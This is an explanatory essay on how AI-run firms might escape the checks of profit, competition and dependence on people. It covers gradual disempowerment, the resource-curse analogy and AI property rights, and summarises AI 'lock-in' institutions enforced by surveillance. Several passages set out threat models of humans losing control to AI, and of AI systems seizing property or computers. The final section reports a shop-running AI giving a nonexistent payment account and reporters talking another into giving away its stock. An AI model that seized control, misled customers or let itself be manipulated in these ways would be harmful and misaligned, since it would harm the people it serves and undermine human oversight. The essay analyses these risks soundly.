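An automated firm might not last longer than an ordinary one. It would keep its skills when people retired, but if its competitors could rent the same AI workers, those skills would give it no advantage, and a better model could displace it quickly. Patel expects companies to rely instead on data and designs that others can't get, such as Tesla's records of millions of hours of driving.

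Automation's effect on what happens after a company fails is clearer. When a company fails today, its employees go to many different employers, which disperses some of its power. The buyer of a failed automated company could acquire its entire workforce intact and ready to work, so failure would disperse even less of a company's power than it does now.

### Profit and loss as an outside check

Automated firms would probably be larger than today's companies. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because it is expensive to arrange every task through the market. A bakery that hired a new baker every morning, for example, would spend much of its day negotiating. A company therefore grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it from outside. If coordinating AI workers costs almost nothing, a company could grow much larger before reaching that point.

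Patel still doubts that a single firm must take over the whole economy. He relies on Branwen's distinction between fast internal measures of success, such as a sales forecast, and the slow external test of whether the company makes money. Bankruptcy is very poor feedback, because it shows only that something was wrong with a company that had made perhaps a billion decisions, but the company cannot explain it away. A firm that does everything internally no longer faces this test and may become very efficient at making things nobody wants.

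Profit and loss would therefore continue to discipline automated firms, but shareholders might have less control over them. This is because the AI managers would know almost everything about the company, while in Patel's view its shareholders would know as little as they do now. Profit also protects the public only if companies still need the public to make a profit.

### How an institution could keep the same goal

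A company can also lose its original purpose while it survives, as American Can did when it left can-making for finance. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could prevent this. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With it, they think, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The process has five steps:

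1. Record the goal in detail. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think about a new technology, but an institution could store an AI mind that had studied its founders' wishes and consult it about new cases.
2. Protect the record. The institution keeps copies in many places and uses error correction, so that no local accident can destroy or alter the goal.
3. Staff the institution with AI systems that share the goal. It then no longer depends on people, who also want status, money and an easy life.
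4. Check for drift. Working AI systems learn from experience, which may change what they want, so the institution regularly restarts the original version and asks it to judge their decisions.
5. Stop outsiders from interfering. This requires overwhelming economic and military power, and enough surveillance to prevent anyone from building a rival.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar scheme, in which an AI enforces a constitution and the original version checks its successors.

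Voting among copies would make the fourth step more effective. With a new model every seven weeks and a 99% chance of preserving the goal at each handover, a single line of models would almost certainly lose it within a century. If three copies drift independently and the institution follows the majority, the chance of preserving the goal rises to about 99.97% at each handover and about 80% over a century. With five copies, the chance over a century is about 99%. But copies with the same training may share a flaw and vote for the same mistake, in which case adding more copies hardly helps.

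Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. The third step is the weakest, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI a chosen goal. They accept this but don't find it reassuring, because they think that if developers keep building more capable systems without solving the problem, people may permanently lose control to AI systems with goals that nobody chose.

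Ordinary companies are a long way from the fifth step. Finnveden and colleagues attribute the instability of past governments to foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion. An automated firm's AI chief executive would not die and its employees would not rebel, but it would still have competitors, and its shareholders could sell it. A fixed goal could even make the firm fail sooner. American Can survived by leaving the can business, and it might have closed if it had been unable to change its goal.

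Extreme stability therefore becomes a danger mainly when an institution has no serious rivals. The scenario in *AGI and Lock-in* begins with most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up such an institution. Its founders would need to secure only a few decades of stability at first, not a million years, and could use that time to make the institution more stable.

### Being needed

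The other limit on companies is that they need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence is the main reason economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but most of their influence comes from being needed. That influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

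| Role | What people can withhold | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Labour | AI systems and robots |
| Customer | Money | Automated firms and rich owners as buyers |
| Taxpayer | Income to tax | Taxes on AI companies |
| Soldier or official | Obedience | Automated weapons, surveillance and administration |

The participation constraint changes first for workers. Suppose a baker adds m to a bakery's income each day and could earn u elsewhere. The bakery will hire him at any daily wage w for which

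u ≤ w ≤ m

If a baker adds $200 of value to a bakery and could earn $120 elsewhere, both sides gain from a wage between those figures. If a machine can then do the same work for $30, the bakery will pay him no more than $30 and he will accept no less than $120, so there is no deal. Once other employers buy the machine, his $120 alternative disappears as well. The bakery has never violated the participation constraint, but the constraint no longer protects the baker because the bakery no longer needs his work.

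Earlier machines replaced weavers and typists, who could move into work that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be able to do almost all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. They also warn that the early signs may be misleading. In a model they adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

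### Customers, taxpayers and soldiers

Household spending is about 70% of the American economy, so most companies must please households or sell to somebody who does. Wages pay for much of that spending. If automation grew an economy from 100 to 1,000 while household spending doubled from 70 to 140, people could buy twice as much, but their share of the economy would fall from 70% to 14%. Companies that ignored them would then give up a seventh of the market instead of most of it.

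Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it might look like prosperity. Absolute disempowerment would be worse. Automated firms could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford enough of them. A family might struggle to heat its home even if films and computer games were nearly free.

Governments depend on people too. They need income to tax, officials to run things and soldiers who will obey orders. If a government mistreats its people badly enough, its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to keep his police loyal. Automated forces would not refuse unless somebody had designed them to, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring the results.

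Cultures face a similar limit, because an idea that harms its followers enough will lose them. The Shakers, an American religious movement, required celibacy and have almost died out. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them to each other, an idea could spread even if it were disastrous for every human who believed it.

These changes could reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits persuading politicians to allow more automation, which makes it richer still. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. They think it could end in a permanent loss of human control, and possibly extinction.

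Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse, and villagers in the Congo rubber concessions could not. But losing that power would be new for most people in a rich democracy, and it is hard to see what would replace it.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how an ordinary company might reach this point. Suppose an AI system can do a junior employee's work better and faster for $10,000 a year. The company's managers like their staff, so they don't fire anyone, but they stop hiring graduates. A recession later gives them a reason to lay off the remaining junior staff. Better systems replace the middle managers, then most senior staff, until only the top executives are left. Finally, the board notices that the AI is better at running the company than the chief executive.

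They call this pyramid replacement, and they admit the last stage is the most speculative. Regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow it, and some clients may pay for a human adviser. But each decision makes sense for the company that makes it, and a company that refuses may lose business to competitors that go ahead.

The "curse" in the title refers to the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often neglect their people because government revenue doesn't depend on them. A government funded by income tax benefits from building schools and roads because they make its citizens more productive, while one funded by oil needs only enough of them to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies a similar source of income, and they think the effect will be stronger because AI, unlike oil, will not run out.

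Oil states vary widely, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had natural resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and an autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

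Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for countries with good institutions today. But the comparison is limited because Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials.

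The Omani case is more worrying. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of the two countries by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Oman's ruler faced a rebellion in the 1970s. If automated forces could have put down any revolt cheaply, he would have had much less reason to build clinics.

Drago and Laine argue that much of the economy could eventually do without ordinary consumers. They are answering the common objection that companies need customers and so cannot all impoverish them. A mine could sell metal to a robot maker that sells robots to the mine, while the owners of both spend the surplus on a colony on Mars. The companies would still have to offer value to somebody, but their only customers might be a few owners, other companies and governments.

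Drago has a business interest in one of the remedies the essays propose, AI that gives individuals control and makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. He co-founded Workshop Labs, according to Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). This interest does not make the argument wrong. The argument is a forecast, based on an analogy, about economies that do not exist yet.

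*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume AI will keep improving without interruption. That assumption matters a great deal, because in another version of Korinek and Suh's model, where some tasks remain impossible to automate, wages fall sharply but later recover. If even a modest part of the work still required people, they would keep some power to refuse.

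### Living from ownership

People who lose their wages could live on income from shares, land or a public fund. Norway's fund holds $300,000 per citizen, and a 3% return on that is $9,000 a year, which is helpful but much less than a wage. Automation might raise returns, but most countries have no such fund, and the richest tenth of American households own roughly 90% of the shares held by American households.

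A government could tax automated firms and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people depend on the government just as the government stopped depending on them. They conclude that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, not that it is wrong.

Ownership also works only if owners can keep what they own. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property as well. AIs with wages and savings would have something to lose if the law broke down. An AI that helped to seize human property would have to worry that its own might be seized next.

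Assadi compares people in this future to the inhabitants of Alaska. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion, and Alaska could not stop them. He thinks the other states refrain mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi adds that Russian industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. Russia was also in a civil war, so confiscation cannot explain all of the fall.

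The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a group of AI systems owns 90% of all wealth, people own the rest, and seizing it would add a probability q that the group later loses everything. Its expected share after the seizure is

100% × (1 − q)

This is less than 90% whenever q is more than 10%. If people owned only 1%, a q of just over 1% would deter the seizure, so, oddly, people would be safer the less they had. But if a single AI held all the power, nobody could take its property later, so q would be zero and the AI would have no reason of this kind to hold back.

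Filan objects that the AI systems could keep property rights for everyone who still produced something and exclude humans, who would not. Assadi replies that every AI will eventually become obsolete as better ones appear, so none of them would want a rule that the useless lose their property. Filan is not fully persuaded, noting that AI systems could run more copies of themselves on computers they seized, which gives them a stronger motive to seize computers than an army has to take land.

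Assadi says his argument holds only if AI develops gradually, so that it emerges within the existing legal system, and if AI systems cannot coordinate perfectly. He sees only a 5% to 10% chance of AI software rapidly improving itself in a runaway process. The best historical counterexample he gives to his argument is Tasmania, where British settlers shared no legal system with the Aboriginal people, killed many of them and removed most of the survivors to an island. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, so he has an interest in the view that AI development can safely continue.

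*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, makes a related proposal to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. Salib and Goldstein argue that under current law, humans and AI systems would each do best by disabling the other first, but that these rights would let the two sides make many small deals that both would want to continue. Assadi says their proposal assumes that AI systems will want to buy human labour, while his own version does not.

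Even if AI systems respected all property rights, those rights would protect only people who owned property. They would not stop food or energy prices from rising, or give anyone a say in what automated firms did. The shareholders in Patel's automated firm, for example, understand very little of what it is doing, even though they own a great deal.

### Laws that require a person in charge

Governments could forbid companies to run without people, and to some extent they already do. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be human. British law requires each company to have at least one human director. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might still let software control a limited liability company with no human members, although other lawyers disagree.

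A company's legally appointed director does not necessarily make its decisions. Suppose an automated firm makes a million decisions a day. A director who spends one minute on each can review 480 in an eight-hour day, or about 0.05%. She could ask another AI to pick out the important ones, but then she would have to trust that AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human supervision to lose ground to competitors that do not.

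Such laws would still be useful, because they give courts someone to punish and governments someone to contact. People at Anthropic carried out the US order of June 2026, but in a fully automated firm the AI systems themselves would have to carry out such an order. A law that kept people in control of the computers, the bank accounts and the off switch would therefore protect the public better than one that only required a person to be listed as a board member.

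Governments would also have to want to enforce it. A country that required human managers might see its companies lose to foreign ones, and its army might face armies with automated weapons. International agreement could reduce this pressure, but countries would need a way to check that others were complying.

### Rival automated firms

Competition might limit automated firms as it limits companies now, and if one tried to seize power, the others would have reason to resist. Assadi's argument depends on there being many AI systems with different interests, and Patel expects markets to keep selecting among firms.

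But companies compete to please whoever has money. If ordinary people had little to spend, competition would make automated firms better at serving each other. Competition also drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a company that keeps its human staff out of kindness has higher costs than one that replaces them. Competition can stop one company from dominating everyone else and still give people no influence over the companies as a group.

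### How far real companies had gone by late 2026

Nobody has yet built a large automated firm, but developers have tried small ones. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the products, set the prices and answered customers, while people stocked the fridge. The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

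By the end of 2025, newer models and better tools had largely ended the shop's weekly losses, according to Anthropic. But reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a version of the AI that ran a vending machine in their newsroom to give away most of its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so these results are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they do show that running even a tiny business involves dealing with people who try to cheat it.

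AI developers have automated more of their own research than of their management. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic measured the share itself, using its own models as raters, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

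OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on. This too is the company's own assessment. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

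Outside researchers have found larger gaps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases are too few to measure how common such failures are, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the two cases suggest that AI can carry out research before it can reliably judge its quality, and managing a company requires that kind of judgement every day.

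The share of work that AI does is also an incomplete measure of how much power people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.
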